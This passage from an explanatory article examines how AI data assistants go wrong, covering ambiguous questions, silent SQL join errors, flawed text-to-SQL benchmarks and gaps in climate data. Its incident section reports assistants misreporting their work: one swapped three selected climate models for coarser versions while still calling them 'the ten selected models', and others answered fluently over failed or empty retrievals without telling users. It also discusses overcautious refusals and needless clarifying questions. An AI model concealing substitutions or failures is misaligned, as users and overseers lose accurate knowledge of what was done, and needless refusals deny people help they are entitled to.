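| Answer and state the assumption | One reading is much more likely than the others | Readers may skip the assumption |
| Show several readings | There are few readings and each is cheap to compute | The answer gets longer, and readers may pick the number they prefer |
| Ask the user | The missing information is something only the user knows | It takes time, and the question may miss the decision that matters |
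| Decline and explain | The data can't support any reading | An overcautious system turns away valid questions |

An objection to the last two is that nobody will use a system that keeps asking questions or refusing to answer. If people go back to a general chatbot that always answers, the cautious system hasn't made them better informed.

There is some evidence against the objection as it applies to asking clarifying questions. In the user study in *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered such questions were more satisfied and felt better understood than people who got an answer straight away. They rated the answers as only slightly more useful (5.6 against 5.4), a difference that could easily be chance. But satisfaction during a study doesn't show whether people would tolerate ten questions a day from a tool at work.

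In the same study, people who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check the result. If the questions missed the decision that mattered, as they often did in Hu and colleagues' work, the conversation would make a wrong answer more convincing.

The objection is stronger when the questions are needless. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), data-science assistants whose instructions encouraged questions often asked them, both when tasks were ambiguous and when they were fully specified. Most of the needless questions were about style, asked for information the assistant already had, or went beyond the task. Stricter instructions reduced these questions, but the assistants then often picked a default without saying so when a task was ambiguous. Changing the instructions affected how often the assistants asked, but did not make them much better at telling when to ask.

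The content of a clarifying question matters too. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a user asked for a figure from a company's two-year tax table. One assistant asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the assistant answered 131,028. Another assistant asked which period the user meant, learned that it was the end of 2019, and gave the correct figure of 73,260.

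The assistant can often avoid asking the user which reading of a question they meant, because computing both answers takes little effort. For "most withdrawals", it can run both queries and report that North had the most withdrawals and South the largest amount. If the same district comes first on both readings, it can say so briefly. Asking makes more sense when there are too many readings to show, or when the answer depends on a fact about the user, such as which hospital they mean by "my hospital".

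A model can show several readings of a question, or ask which one the user meant, only if it notices that there is a choice. It can state its assumptions without noticing, by describing its query in words, which can also reveal a mix-up between net and gross debt. A user who meant the amount would see "ranked by number of withdrawals" under the answer and could correct it. The description won't reveal something the query leaves out, such as a filter for summary rows. The next section covers errors of that kind.

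A refusal is more useful if it explains what is missing and what the data could answer instead. For the patient with allergies, the assistant could reply: "The database doesn't record how serious an allergy is. I can list all the recorded allergies with their descriptions." Models don't always identify what is missing correctly. On one set of databases in ABISS, their explanations were right 68% of the time when they relied on their own diagnosis of the problem and 88% of the time when the test gave them the diagnosis. They had the most difficulty when the database held two kinds of record but no way to link them. For example, a database might list patients and laboratory samples without recording which patient each sample came from.

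An assistant can answer the question about 2025 rather than refuse it or ask for clarification. If it has access to several datasets, it can say "second or third, depending on the dataset" and state its assumptions. If it has only one, it can give that dataset's ranking, as long as it adds that it hasn't checked the others.

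## Checking the query for errors that change the number

Even when a question is clear and the data can answer it, the assistant's query can return the wrong number. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *NL2SQL-BUGs*, examined 667 wrong queries that the model CodeS wrote for BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. Only nine had syntax errors, which a database rejects, and the other 658 had errors that the database would not flag.

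### Mistakes that run without an error message

Liu and colleagues collected 999 wrong queries from several text-to-SQL systems and sorted the mistakes into nine categories and 31 narrower types. The table matches six common mistakes to the closest of these types. The percentages in the last column are approximate because they are back-calculated from other figures in the results. They don't add up to 100%, since a query can contain several mistakes and the table omits many types.

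| Mistake | Example | Closest type | Share of wrong queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong column | Sea temperature in place of the whole surface | Attribute mismatch | 36% |
| Wrong filter | A search for "USA" where the table has "United States" | Value mismatch | 24% |
| | No filter for the year in the question | Explicit condition missing | 12% |
| Duplicated rows after a join | Emissions added once per permit | Table redundancy | 12% |
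| | | DISTINCT | 9% |
| Wrong level of aggregation | One budget line given as the whole budget | Clause missing | 9% |
| | | Aggregate functions | 7% |
| Wrong denominator | Deaths per resident, not per patient | None | – |
| Wrong unit | Kilograms labelled as tonnes | None | – |

Some of these matches are approximate. For example, an unnecessary table ("table redundancy") doesn't always duplicate rows, and a query can also include DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that removes duplicates, when it shouldn't. The shares describe queries from older systems, the newest of which used GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues kept only one copy of identical queries. Newer models may make a different mix of mistakes.

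The missing types matter for scientific data. A query can look normal even though a wrong filter or count can give it the wrong denominator, and a column name that doesn't state the unit can lead to the wrong unit.

### How a join duplicates rows

A join combines two tables by matching their rows. Suppose that a database has a table of facilities with their annual emissions, and a separate table with one row for each permit:

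| Facility | Emissions (tonnes) | Number of permits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 |
| B | 200 | 3 |
| C | 50 | 1 |

Someone asks for the total and average emissions of the facilities that hold a permit. The model writes:

```
SELECT SUM(f.emissions_t) AS total,
       AVG(f.emissions_t) AS mean
FROM facilities f
JOIN permits p ON p.facility_id = f.id;
```

The join looks reasonable, because only the permits table shows which facilities have one. But a join returns a row for every match, so facility B appears three times:

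| Facility | Emissions (tonnes) | Permit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 |
| B | 200 | 2 |
| B | 200 | 3 |
| B | 200 | 4 |
| C | 50 | 5 |

The database adds up the emissions column to get 750 tonnes, then divides by five rows to get a mean of 150. The assistant would then write something like "Facilities with a permit emitted 750 tonnes in total, an average of 150 tonnes per facility." The correct total is 350 tonnes, and the correct mean is 350 / 3, or about 117.

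Nothing in that sentence looks wrong, though a reader who knows the number of facilities could catch it, because 750 divided by 150 is five and there are only three. In general, if facility i emits x<sub>i</sub> tonnes and holds n<sub>i</sub> permits, the query calculates

mean = Σ n<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> / Σ n<sub>i</sub>

The mean is weighted by number of permits, so it is too high when facilities with more permits also emit more. If every facility held two permits, the mean would be correct but the total would be twice the true value.

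Duplicates can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. If these facilities were a sample from a larger group, the standard error of the mean would be about 44 tonnes with three rows and 32 tonnes with five. The extra rows add no information, but the formula treats each copy of facility B as a new observation.

Two counts expose the problem:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) AS row_count,
       COUNT(DISTINCT f.id) AS facilities
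FROM facilities f
JOIN permits p ON p.facility_id = f.id;
```

The result is five rows and three facilities. A query that adds up emissions by facility should have the same number of both.

Checking the row count alone isn't enough. Suppose the question is about all three facilities, but B holds two permits and C holds none. The join then returns three rows, which matches the number of facilities, but it counts B twice and leaves out C, giving a total of 500 tonnes. The second count reveals the error because it shows only two facilities.

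The repair is to use the permits table only as a filter:

```
SELECT SUM(emissions_t) AS total,
       AVG(emissions_t) AS mean
FROM facilities
WHERE id IN (SELECT facility_id FROM permits);
```

This returns 350 and about 117. The shortcut `SUM(DISTINCT emissions_t)` removes repeated amounts, not repeated facilities. It also returns 350 here, but if A and C both emitted 100 tonnes, it would count that amount only once.

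### How BIRD and Spider 2.0 score a query

Most published accuracy figures for text-to-SQL come from a few benchmarks. *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* describes one of them, BIRD, which has 12,751 questions with reference queries over 95 databases. Many of the questions come with a hint that explains a term or code in the data, but real users seldom provide such hints.

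BIRD's main measure, execution accuracy, compares query results as sets of rows, so row order and duplicate rows don't affect the score. A list that names facility B three times can therefore pass, while an incorrect total of 750 tonnes would fail unless the reference query has the same mistake. In *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, Beskorovainyi (2026) first used a stricter comparison that counted duplicates. Switching to the official method and clean copies of the databases raised the scores by 3.6 to 5.5 percentage points.

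Spider 2.0 uses business databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and some of its questions need over 100 lines of SQL. Systems submit result tables, which the benchmark compares with its own. The best-known version, Spider 2.0-Snow, has 547 questions.

| System | Benchmark | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentar-Scale-SQL | BIRD | 81.67% | September 2025 |
| Gemini-SQL2 (Google) | BIRD | 80.04% | June 2026 |
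| GPT-5.5-xhigh (OpenAI) | BIRD | about 72.8% | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | BIRD | about 70.9% | June 2026 |
| Native mini | Spider 2.0-Snow | 90.31% | May 2026 |
| Ask Data (AT&T and RelationalAI) | Spider 2.0-Snow | 86.28% | May 2026 |
| ByteBrain-Agent (ByteDance) | Spider 2.0-Snow | 84.10% | May 2026 |

The June figures come from The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, and the Spider figures from the leaderboard on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) describes a system that passed 80% nine months before Google's did, by generating several queries, refining them and choosing between them. Google could still report first place, probably because BIRD ranks single models separately. Google Cloud describes that ranking as a test of the model itself, with limits on the preprocessing, retrieval and multi-step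 methods that often raise scores. People who know SQL score 92.96% on BIRD.

The rest of the system can matter as much as the model. On Spider 2.0-Snow, Claude 4 Sonnet scores 25.78% with the benchmark's basic agent, 38.39% in a system from Chat2DB and 61.43% in one from Meituan.

A system's score also depends on which questions it is tested on. *LuthorSQL* (2026) reports a system that scored 59.39% on BIRD's public development questions and 68.03% on its hidden test questions, a gap its developers couldn't explain. A system built on GPT-5 scores 65.63% on Spider 2.0-Snow. But in *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo et al., 2026), where the model works through each task over several turns, GPT-5 completed only 8.67% of tasks in one setting and 17.00% in another. Newer models would probably do better on all of these tests, but a score on one test would still be a poor guide to scores on the others.

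### Errors in the reference queries

A benchmark can only be as accurate as its reference queries. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the questions in Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD (263 of 498), and in 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries (76 of 121). They counted ambiguous questions and wrong hints as well as wrong SQL.

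The search had three steps:

1. A program running OpenAI's o3 model examined each question. It wrote small test queries, ran them on the database and listed any errors it suspected.
2. Two of the researchers independently checked every question that the program had flagged. When they disagreed, all four discussed the case.
3. The researchers looked for the same errors in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also added errors from an earlier audit by SQL experts at Arcwise.

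The most common problem, present in 58% of the flawed questions on each benchmark, was a reference query that didn't fit the data. In a database of California schools, for example, several queries about schools omitted the filter that separates schools from school districts. In another database, each event could have several budget rows, and the queries didn't add them up. Four of the Spider 2.0 queries duplicated rows through a join or similar operation, as in the permits example.

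Other errors came from unfamiliar definitions. Several BIRD queries calculated a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which gives an age one year too high for anyone who hasn't yet had their birthday that year. One Spider 2.0 question was about the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, in the Persian Gulf. The reference query swapped the two numbers, which put the point in north-western Ukraine.

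Jin and colleagues then measured how much these errors affect scores. They drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that had errors, and ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%. The largest fall was from 56% to 52%, and the largest rise was CHESS's, from 62% to 81%.

| System | Rank before correction | Rank after correction |
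|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |

GSR's score rose slightly, but it fell nine places because most other systems' scores rose more. The rank correlation between the two versions was only 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order. With 100 questions and many systems only a few points apart, some reshuffling is unsurprising, so the corrected order isn't a reliable ranking either. But both versions used the same sample, so drawing different questions can't explain the change in order.

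A wrong reference query can also lead a benchmark to mark a wrong answer as right. In *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, an earlier version of the study, Jin and colleagues traced part of OpenSearch-SQL's fall to four questions that required a count without duplicates. Both the system and the benchmark's human annotators had left out DISTINCT, so the benchmark had accepted all four wrong answers.

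### What the scores imply about real error rates

The 52.8% is the share of test questions that are flawed, not the share of answers that systems get wrong. Correcting the flaws raised the scores of 12 of the 16 systems. For the average system, about 16 of the 100 answers changed from wrong to right and eight from right to wrong, so its score rose by about eight points. The published scores therefore probably understate how well these systems answer clear questions with correct reference queries.

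Real questions are often less clear than the benchmark's. Jin and colleagues rewrote 19 of the 100 questions to remove ambiguities and other faults, but nobody rewrites the questions that users ask a data assistant. The assistant's error rate in use could therefore be higher than on either version of the benchmark.

The share of questions found to be flawed also depends on how strict the reviewer is. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o screen BIRD's full development set, then checked its findings by hand and found errors in 6.9% of the questions. The Arcwise audit of Mini-Dev found errors in about 32%, and Jin and colleagues found them in 52.8% of the same subset. Part of the difference comes from what counts as an error, since a reviewer who requires one clear reading and an exact output format will reject more questions than one who looks only for wrong SQL.

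The high scores on Spider 2.0-Snow are harder to interpret, because if most of the reference queries had errors, a system that always answered correctly should often have failed. XLANG Lab updated its reference queries in October 2025, after the version that Jin and colleagues checked, and this may explain much of the 90%. Some errors also don't change the result. Less reassuringly, developers may also have adapted their systems to the benchmark's quirks. The lab has published all the expected answers, and seven of the audited questions counted an answer as correct only if it removed quotation marks, which the questions didn't mention. The leaderboard alone doesn't show how much each of these contributes.

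None of these figures is an error rate for a particular climate or health database. The builder needs test questions about that database to measure its error rate.

### Checks a builder can run

The easiest check is to count rows, as in the permits example. Before the assistant runs a query, the builder's program can look up what one row of each table represents, such as a facility, a permit or a month. It can then compare the number of rows with the number of distinct items after every join. For the question about 2025, each year should have twelve monthly rows per dataset. If the query included `COUNT(*)` and ran in early November 2026, it would return only ten rows per dataset for 2026, showing that the year is incomplete.

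A second check compares the result with a known total. If an emissions registry publishes a total of 350 tonnes, the assistant should withhold a result of 750 tonnes. This check also catches most unit errors, because mistaking kilograms for tonnes changes the result by a factor of 1,000. The two totals must be defined the same way, and the check can't detect errors that don't change the total, such as a wrong denominator. For rates, the assistant can give both the numerator and the denominator, as in "12 deaths among 400 patients", so that readers can see who was counted in the denominator.

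The case for both checks rests more on arithmetic than on experiments, but there is some evidence for testing queries against the data. The program that Jin and colleagues used does this. On BIRD Mini-Dev, they confirmed 83% of its 274 warnings, and it found 138 of the 161 errors from the Arcwise audit. About half of the questions were flawed, as in PremiseSQL, so a smaller share of its warnings would probably be correct in ordinary use. The program took about five steps and cost $0.44 per question, or $1.11 on the larger Spider 2.0 databases.

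Asking a model to read the query without running anything seems to work less well. Liu and colleagues gave six models correct and incorrect queries in nearly equal numbers. The models classified about 75% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o caught 85% of the incorrect queries but also rejected 31% of the correct ones. When a query had an error involving DISTINCT, the models named that problem at most 7% of the time. They never identified a wrong type of join, such as one that drops students who haven't taken a course from a list of all students. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are probably better reviewers. They would still have trouble with the permits query, because it is wrong only if a facility can hold more than one permit, and the SQL doesn't show that.

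Builders can also test a query by changing the data. In one BIRD question about racing, the reference query sorted lap times as text, which places "11:00" before "2:00". The mistake didn't affect the answer on the original data, so Jin and colleagues added a lap of 11 minutes to reveal it. In the emissions example, if someone adds a fourth permit for facility B to a test copy of the database, the correct total is still 350 tonnes, but the total from the faulty join rises from 750 to 950.

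Evidence is mixed on whether writing several queries or programs and comparing their results improves accuracy. In *SheetAlign* (2026), a small model wrote four candidate programs for each spreadsheet task, and the system chose between them by comparing their results. Accuracy rose from 30.4% to 32.8%. Beskorovainyi had one model write five queries for each BIRD question and took the most common result. This used about five times as much text, and accuracy changed by −0.07 and +0.13 points in two comparisons.

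Repeated attempts by the same model aren't independent, so if the model misunderstands a table, most of its queries will contain the same mistake. Queries written by different authors can also share an error, as when OpenSearch-SQL's queries and the benchmark's own both left out DISTINCT. A second query is more useful if it calculates the answer in a different way. For the permits question, it could first build a list of unique facilities and then add up their emissions. If the two results differ, the assistant should look for the reason before it answers, instead of simply choosing one.

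Sending error messages back to the model helps with crashes but not with silent errors, as in the hydrology tests. In Beskorovainyi's tests, it raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.4 points, and the entire gain came from queries that had failed to run.

If the assistant describes its query in plain words, it has to base the description on the SQL. A model that sees the user's question may repeat it, as in "Total emissions of facilities that hold a permit." A description of the SQL would read "Matches facilities to permits and adds up emissions once for each match." An expert might notice from this that a facility with several permits is counted more than once, but most other readers would also need to see the counts, such as "5 rows, 3 facilities."

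When the checks pass, the answer can mention them briefly: "The three facilities with a permit emitted 350 tonnes in total, about 117 tonnes each. The query counted each facility once, and the total matches the registry's published figure." The program should add the second sentence only if it ran both checks. If the model writes that sentence from memory, the reader can't rely on it.

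## Finding and reporting gaps in the data

A query can pass all these checks and still give a biased answer, because the checks apply only to data in the database. If a region has no weather stations, or a hospital never sent in its figures, the database averages whatever is left, and the result looks the same as one from complete data.

### How missing data bias an answer

Suppose that a health database holds these figures for July:

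| District | Heat-related deaths |
|---|---|
| North | 12 |
| South | 0 |
| East | (no report) |

SQL's `AVG` function skips empty cells, so it returns 6 deaths per district. If someone has filled the empty cell with a zero, it returns 4. The first average is correct only if East had as many deaths as the average of the other two districts, and the second only if East had none. If the cell is still empty, the program can detect the gap by comparing `COUNT(*)`, which returns three, with `COUNT(deaths)`, which returns two. If East has no row at all, both counts return two, and the program has to compare the table with a full list of districts.

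Stations that open and close cause a different problem. Suppose a valley station averages 15 °C and a mountain station averages 5 °C. If the mountain station closes, the average jumps from 10 °C to 15 °C, although the weather hasn't changed. Climate centres avoid this by averaging each station's difference from its own baseline, called an anomaly. If both places have warmed by 1 °C, the average anomaly is 1 °C with or without the mountain station. Anomalies help less if the mountain was warming faster than the valley.

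Surveys have gaps too, because they miss people who have no phone, live in care homes or never answer. For a simple average, the error is

bias = f × (mean of the observed part − mean of the missing part)

where f is the share that is missing. Suppose that a phone survey can't reach 10% of adults, and that 30% of them smoke, compared with 15% of the rest. The bias is 0.10 × (15 − 30) = −1.5 percentage points, so the survey finds 15% when the true figure is 16.5%. With 10,000 respondents, the 95% interval runs from about 14.3% to 15.7% and excludes the true value. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Statisticians can give more weight to groups that respond less often, but this works only if the people they missed resemble the people they reached in the same group.

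### "No effect" and "no data"

"Heatwaves had no effect on hospital admissions here" can describe three situations. A large study may have found an effect close to zero with a narrow interval. A small study may have found an interval so wide that it includes both zero and a large effect. Or nobody may have collected the data. Only the first situation is evidence that the effect is small.

Data assistants can turn the third situation into the first. Kuznetsov and colleagues catalogued 28 incidents from their own climate assistants, and several are of this kind. In one, an assistant looked up natural hazards for a coastal city prone to storm surges. The source had failed to link its records to the city, so the table came back empty, with the message "no disasters recorded for this location". The assistant repeated that phrase in its answers, where a reader could take it to mean that the risk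 was low.

A failed download can also look like an empty result. After a software update broke one system's literature search, the system recorded "no relevant documents found" in each affected session and answered without any literature. The developers later discovered this from 28 identical errors in the logs. In another session, climate data extraction failed and the table of variables arrived empty, but the assistant still wrote a fluent answer without warning the user.

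A program can prevent some of this by recording a separate status for a true zero, a missing value and a failed retrieval. It should pass that status to the model along with the result, because an empty table could mean any of the three.

### How the Arctic changes a global average

The area north of latitude 66.5° is about 4.1% of the Earth's surface. Suppose it warmed by 3 °C and the rest of the world by 1 °C, and the data are on a grid with rows that each span the same number of degrees of latitude.

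| Method | Calculation | Mean warming |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each cell by its area | 0.041 × 3 + 0.959 × 1 | 1.08 °C |
| Leave the Arctic out | 1 | 1.00 °C |
| Read the empty Arctic cells as zero | 0.041 × 0 + 0.959 × 1 | 0.96 °C |
| Average the rows without weights | 0.131 × 3 + 0.869 × 1 | 1.26 °C |

The last method is inaccurate because every row has the same number of cells, but the rows get shorter towards the poles. The Arctic spans 23.5 of the 180 degrees of latitude, so it contains 13.1% of the rows. The usual correction is to weight each cell by the cosine of its latitude. At 80° the weight is 0.17, compared with 1 at the equator.

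In xarray, a Python library for gridded data, the correct and incorrect versions differ only slightly:

```
w = np.cos(np.deg2rad(t.lat))
t.mean(("lat", "lon"))                # 1.26
t.weighted(w).mean(("lat", "lon"))    # 1.08
```

If the Arctic cells are empty, both lines return 1.00 without a warning, because xarray skips missing values by default. One more calculation reveals the gap:

```
has_data = t.notnull().astype(float)
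has_data.weighted(w).mean(("lat", "lon"))   # 0.959
```

This is the share of the Earth's surface with data. A plain count of cells would give 87%, which overstates the gap.

None of the four averages looks absurd, so a reader couldn't tell which is correct. The errors are also large enough to affect the ranking of 2025. If the Arctic was half a degree warmer in one year than in another and the rest of the world was the same, the global averages would differ by 0.02 °C, but a dataset without the Arctic would show a tie.

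### The gaps in HadCRUT4

A gap like this affected HadCRUT4, one of the main records of global temperature, produced by the UK's Met Office and the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. HadCRUT4 divided the world into cells of 5° by 5°, left a cell empty if it had no observations that month, and calculated the global average from only the cells with data. This was defensible because it avoided inventing temperatures, but it had the same effect as assuming that the empty areas were warming at the average rate of the others. The empty areas included parts of the Arctic, which was warming much faster.

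Kevin Cowtan and Robert Way measured the effect in a 2014 paper, *Coverage bias in the HadCRUT4 temperature series and its impact on recent temperature trends*. HadCRUT4 covered about 84% of the globe in recent decades, with the main gaps at the poles and in Africa. They filled the gaps with two methods. Kriging estimates an empty cell from the cells around it, giving more weight to nearer ones. The second method also used satellite measurements of the air above the surface. To test both methods, they hid cells that had observations and checked how well each method predicted them.

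The satellite method raised the estimated warming trend for 1997 to 2012 from about 0.05 °C to about 0.12 °C per decade. Missing Arctic data therefore accounted for part of the apparent pause in global warming that people were debating at the time. The trend was unusually sensitive to errors from missing data because the period was short and began around a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that raises global temperatures. Estimates of longer trends changed much less.

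The HadCRUT5 temperature record, which the Met Office and its partners described in 2021, comes in two versions. One leaves grid cells without observations empty, as HadCRUT4 did. The other fills them with a statistical method closely related to kriging, but only where the observations are close enough to be informative, so some early cells remain empty. Each version contains 200 slightly different estimates of the record, and the spread among them shows how uncertain the values are. HadCRUT5 shows more warming than HadCRUT4, partly because it represents the Arctic better and partly because it uses revised sea temperatures.

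An assistant that uses HadCRUT5 has to state which version it queried, because a check for empty cells may find none in the filled version even though many of the values are estimates. ERA5, a reanalysis, also has values where nobody took a measurement. To find out what was observed, the assistant needs a separate map of the observations or the dataset's documentation.

### Incidents in climate data assistants

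The 28 incidents come from four systems, including CMIP-Forge, that Kuznetsov and colleagues developed between 2023 and 2026. Many of the incidents involve data that didn't match the question, and the following four produced no error message.

In one case, a user asked for an ice-core record from Antarctica, and the top result was NGRIP, a core from Greenland. The search matched the words about ice cores but did not account for the hemisphere. The wrong dataset reached the output, and the team caught it only when they reviewed a benchmark. Similar searches returned ocean sound recordings mostly from the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, instead of the Pacific, and ocean profiles from 2006 instead of 2019.

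In the second incident, an assistant was averaging the output of an ocean model with an irregular mesh, in which the cells vary in size. It found the file that lists the area of each cell but used the cosine of latitude as weights instead. Cosine weights are right for a regular grid, but on an irregular mesh they give too much weight to regions where the cells are small and numerous. The result was acceptable only because of the shape of that particular mesh.

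In the third case, an assistant lost access to a high-resolution version of a climate model partway through an analysis and replaced it with another version. It recorded the change correctly in its log, which few readers of the answer would open. In a related but worse case, the team had selected ten models for a regional study, including three chosen because they were detailed enough to represent the region's mountains. In a later session, the assistant replaced those three with coarser versions and still presented the result as "the ten selected models". It mentioned smaller substitutions in footnotes, but not this one.

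The fourth is an error of comparison. A system calculated future climate change by subtracting a reanalysis of the past from a model's projection of the future. If M is the model and R the reanalysis, then

M<sub>future</sub> − R<sub>past</sub> = (M<sub>future</sub> − M<sub>past</sub>) + (M<sub>past</sub> − R<sub>past</sub>)

The first bracket is the change the user wants, and the second is the model's error about the past. For example, if the model gives 15.5 °C for the past and 17.5 °C for the future, and the reanalysis gives 15.0 °C for the past, the system reports 2.5 °C of warming instead of 2.0 °C. In the real case, the mistake added warming that wasn't there and accounted for most of an apparent drying of the region. An outside reviewer caught it. Both datasets were correct and complete, but nothing in the files indicated that one shouldn't be subtracted from the other.

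One of the incidents was an ordinary programming error, not a language model's mistake. For more than two years, a system passed latitude and longitude to a biodiversity database in the wrong order. The model made the error harder to notice. When a question about an inland garden returned a deep-sea fish, the model generated the explanation that the fish "signals proximity to marine systems".

### Five requirements for datasets

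Kuznetsov and colleagues argue that an expert would have avoided many of these errors by using knowledge that isn't in the files. They cite a survey in which only 8% of 4,041 papers describing datasets stated limits on how far the data generalise. They propose AWARE, a set of five requirements for datasets that automated systems will use.

| Requirement | What the dataset should provide | Incident it addresses |
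|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Data, licences and access that a program can handle without a human, and a list of what it requested and received | The empty table behind a fluent answer |
| Well-described | Checked units, grids, cell areas, places and periods | The Greenland core |
| Auditable | A fixed version, a record of where the data came from, and rules for substitutions | The replaced model versions |
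| Recipe-equipped | Tested code for loading and handling the data | The unused cell-area file |
| Epistemically labelled | A label such as "observation", "reanalysis" or "model output", and the comparisons it allows | The subtracted reanalysis |

The requirements fit the incidents well, but this is weak evidence that the requirements would work. The authors audited their own systems, chose which incidents to include, and used them to support their own proposal. They state that the catalogue can't be used to calculate rates. One of the systems also has few formal logs, and the others' logs have gaps. Still, outsiders could hardly have found most of these cases, and developers have little reason to invent failures of their own software.

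The cell-area case also shows the limits of better descriptions, since the assistant had already found the right file. Kuznetsov and colleagues therefore also want programs to check the code before it runs, for example by rejecting an average without area weights. The experiment with tested hydrology tools supports restricting what a model can do, but it didn't test AWARE. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest testing AWARE directly by comparing the same model and tools on an ordinary dataset and an enriched one, but they report no results.

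### How often the numbers are wrong

A benchmark gives a better idea of frequency than a catalogue of incidents. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TerraBench*, set 403 tasks that combine weather and climate data, satellite images, maps and simulations. The models had 77 tools, and a typical task took dozens of steps. An answer counted as correct if it fell within a tolerance λ of the reference value y:

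|answer − y| ≤ λ, where λ = max(absolute tolerance, relative tolerance × |y|, a minimum set for that quantity)

A separate score measured whether the model chose suitable tools, gave them the right settings and used them in a sensible order.

| Model | Tool-use score (out of 100) | Answers within tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2 | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.0 | 21.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 15.2% |
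| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9 | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 40.0 | 5.9% |

According to the abstract, more than 84% of numerical answers fell outside the tolerance for all models, and Kuznetsov and colleagues repeat the figure. In the detailed results, the top two models missed on about 77% and 79% of answers, and every other model missed on more than 84%. The abstract's figure seems to come from a different measure, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed tasks that included a numerical miss, which was 84.6%.

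The benchmark gives no credit for an answer that is missing or in the wrong format, so some of these misses weren't wrong numbers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, format problems occurred in 85% of the failed tasks. A reader would notice a missing answer, so the share of plausible but wrong numbers must be lower than the headline figure. Newer models would probably also do better.

In 70% to 97% of failed tasks, depending on the model, the model gave a tool a wrong setting, such as the wrong region, period or threshold. A model that requests the wrong period gets data that don't cover the question, even if the dataset is complete. Nguyen and colleagues don't count these coverage errors separately, so the benchmark doesn't measure how common they are.

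### What recent assistants do about coverage

Several recent climate assistants look for gaps in the data at some stage, but they can also create them. *CLIMATEAGENT* describes checks that the data cover enough time, that fields aren't empty and that values are physically plausible. However, the system writes eight candidate scripts to download forecast data, which can differ in the area, period or variables they request, and accepts the first one that runs without an error. A script that requests too small an area can pass this step, so the later checks have to catch it. The system completed all 85 of its benchmark tasks in the sense that it produced a report each time, which doesn't show that the data covered the question.

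A search by place and period helps at an earlier stage. In *AutoClimDS*, Jaber, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a searchable map of about 208,000 climate datasets that records the place and period each one covers. Without it, GPT-5.1 with web search invented dataset names or chose sources that covered the wrong places or years. But the search looks for datasets whose period overlaps with the one requested, and the overlap can be partial. For example, a dataset that runs from 2015 to 2025 covers only six of the 41 years in a request for 1980 to 2020. The system can also switch to another dataset with the same variable if the chosen one is inaccessible, which is how the substituted models got into Kuznetsov and colleagues' study.

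A dataset's recorded coverage may be a guess. *Towards Intelligent Geospatial Data Discovery* (Liu, Li and Khosravi Kazazi, 2026) describes a system in which a language model can infer a dataset's area and period from its written description if the catalogue doesn't list them. This makes more datasets searchable, but the assistant should say when coverage was inferred. Even a correct entry gives only the outer limits of the data. "Global, 1850 to present" was a fair description of HadCRUT4, although many of its Arctic cells were empty.

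*ClimAgent* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes geographic sampling bias among the criteria for grading its assistant's reports. This rewards reports that discuss gaps but doesn't make the assistant check for them. In the paper's example, a user asked about the path of Typhoon Doksuri in 2023 and its effect on China's weather. The assistant's literature searches failed because of missing software, so it relied on "typical impacts of typhoons". In its final answer, it said that the impacts "likely" included heavy rain and flooding and that a detailed analysis would need more data. This partly warned the user but didn't disclose that the searches had failed.

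The same answer contains a less visible gap. It described Doksuri as fluctuating between a tropical storm and a tropical depression, but Doksuri was a super typhoon at its peak. The dataset was complete, with 106 rows on the storm, but the assistant had printed them with a command that normally shows only the first and last few rows of a long table. It probably saw the storm's weak beginning and end but not the middle. A program can prevent this by calculating the maximum over all the rows and giving it to the model.

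### What a coverage statement should say

A coverage statement should tell the reader:

- which places, periods and groups have data, as a share of the area or population and not only as a number of rows;
- what is missing, and whether nobody measured it or the system failed to retrieve it;
- whether the calculation skipped the gaps, filled them or used a substitute;
- how much the gaps could change the answer.

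The last item is the most likely to be left out, though a rough version is often easy to calculate. In the Arctic example, if the missing region warmed by between 1 °C and 4 °C, the global mean lies between 1.00 °C and 1.12 °C. This result depends on a judgement about how much the missing region could plausibly have warmed, so the assistant should state that judgement.

For that example, the statement could read: "The areas with data, which make up 96% of the Earth's surface, warmed by 1.00 °C on average. There are no data for the Arctic north of 66.5°. If that region warmed by 3 °C, the global average would be 1.08 °C."

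For the 2025 question, an assistant that uses ERA5 could write: "This ranking uses all twelve months of each year and covers the whole globe. In places with few instruments, including much of the Arctic, the temperatures depend more on a weather model than on local measurements. Other datasets may rank the years differently."

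## Reporting the effect size and its margin

Even when the query is right and the data are reasonably complete, the assistant still has to report how large the effect is and how far off that figure could be. For the question about 2025, the effect size is the temperature difference between 2025 and 2023, the year closest to it in temperature. Most published figures give each year's warming since the late nineteenth century, with margins far too wide for comparing two recent years.

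### How warm 2025 was

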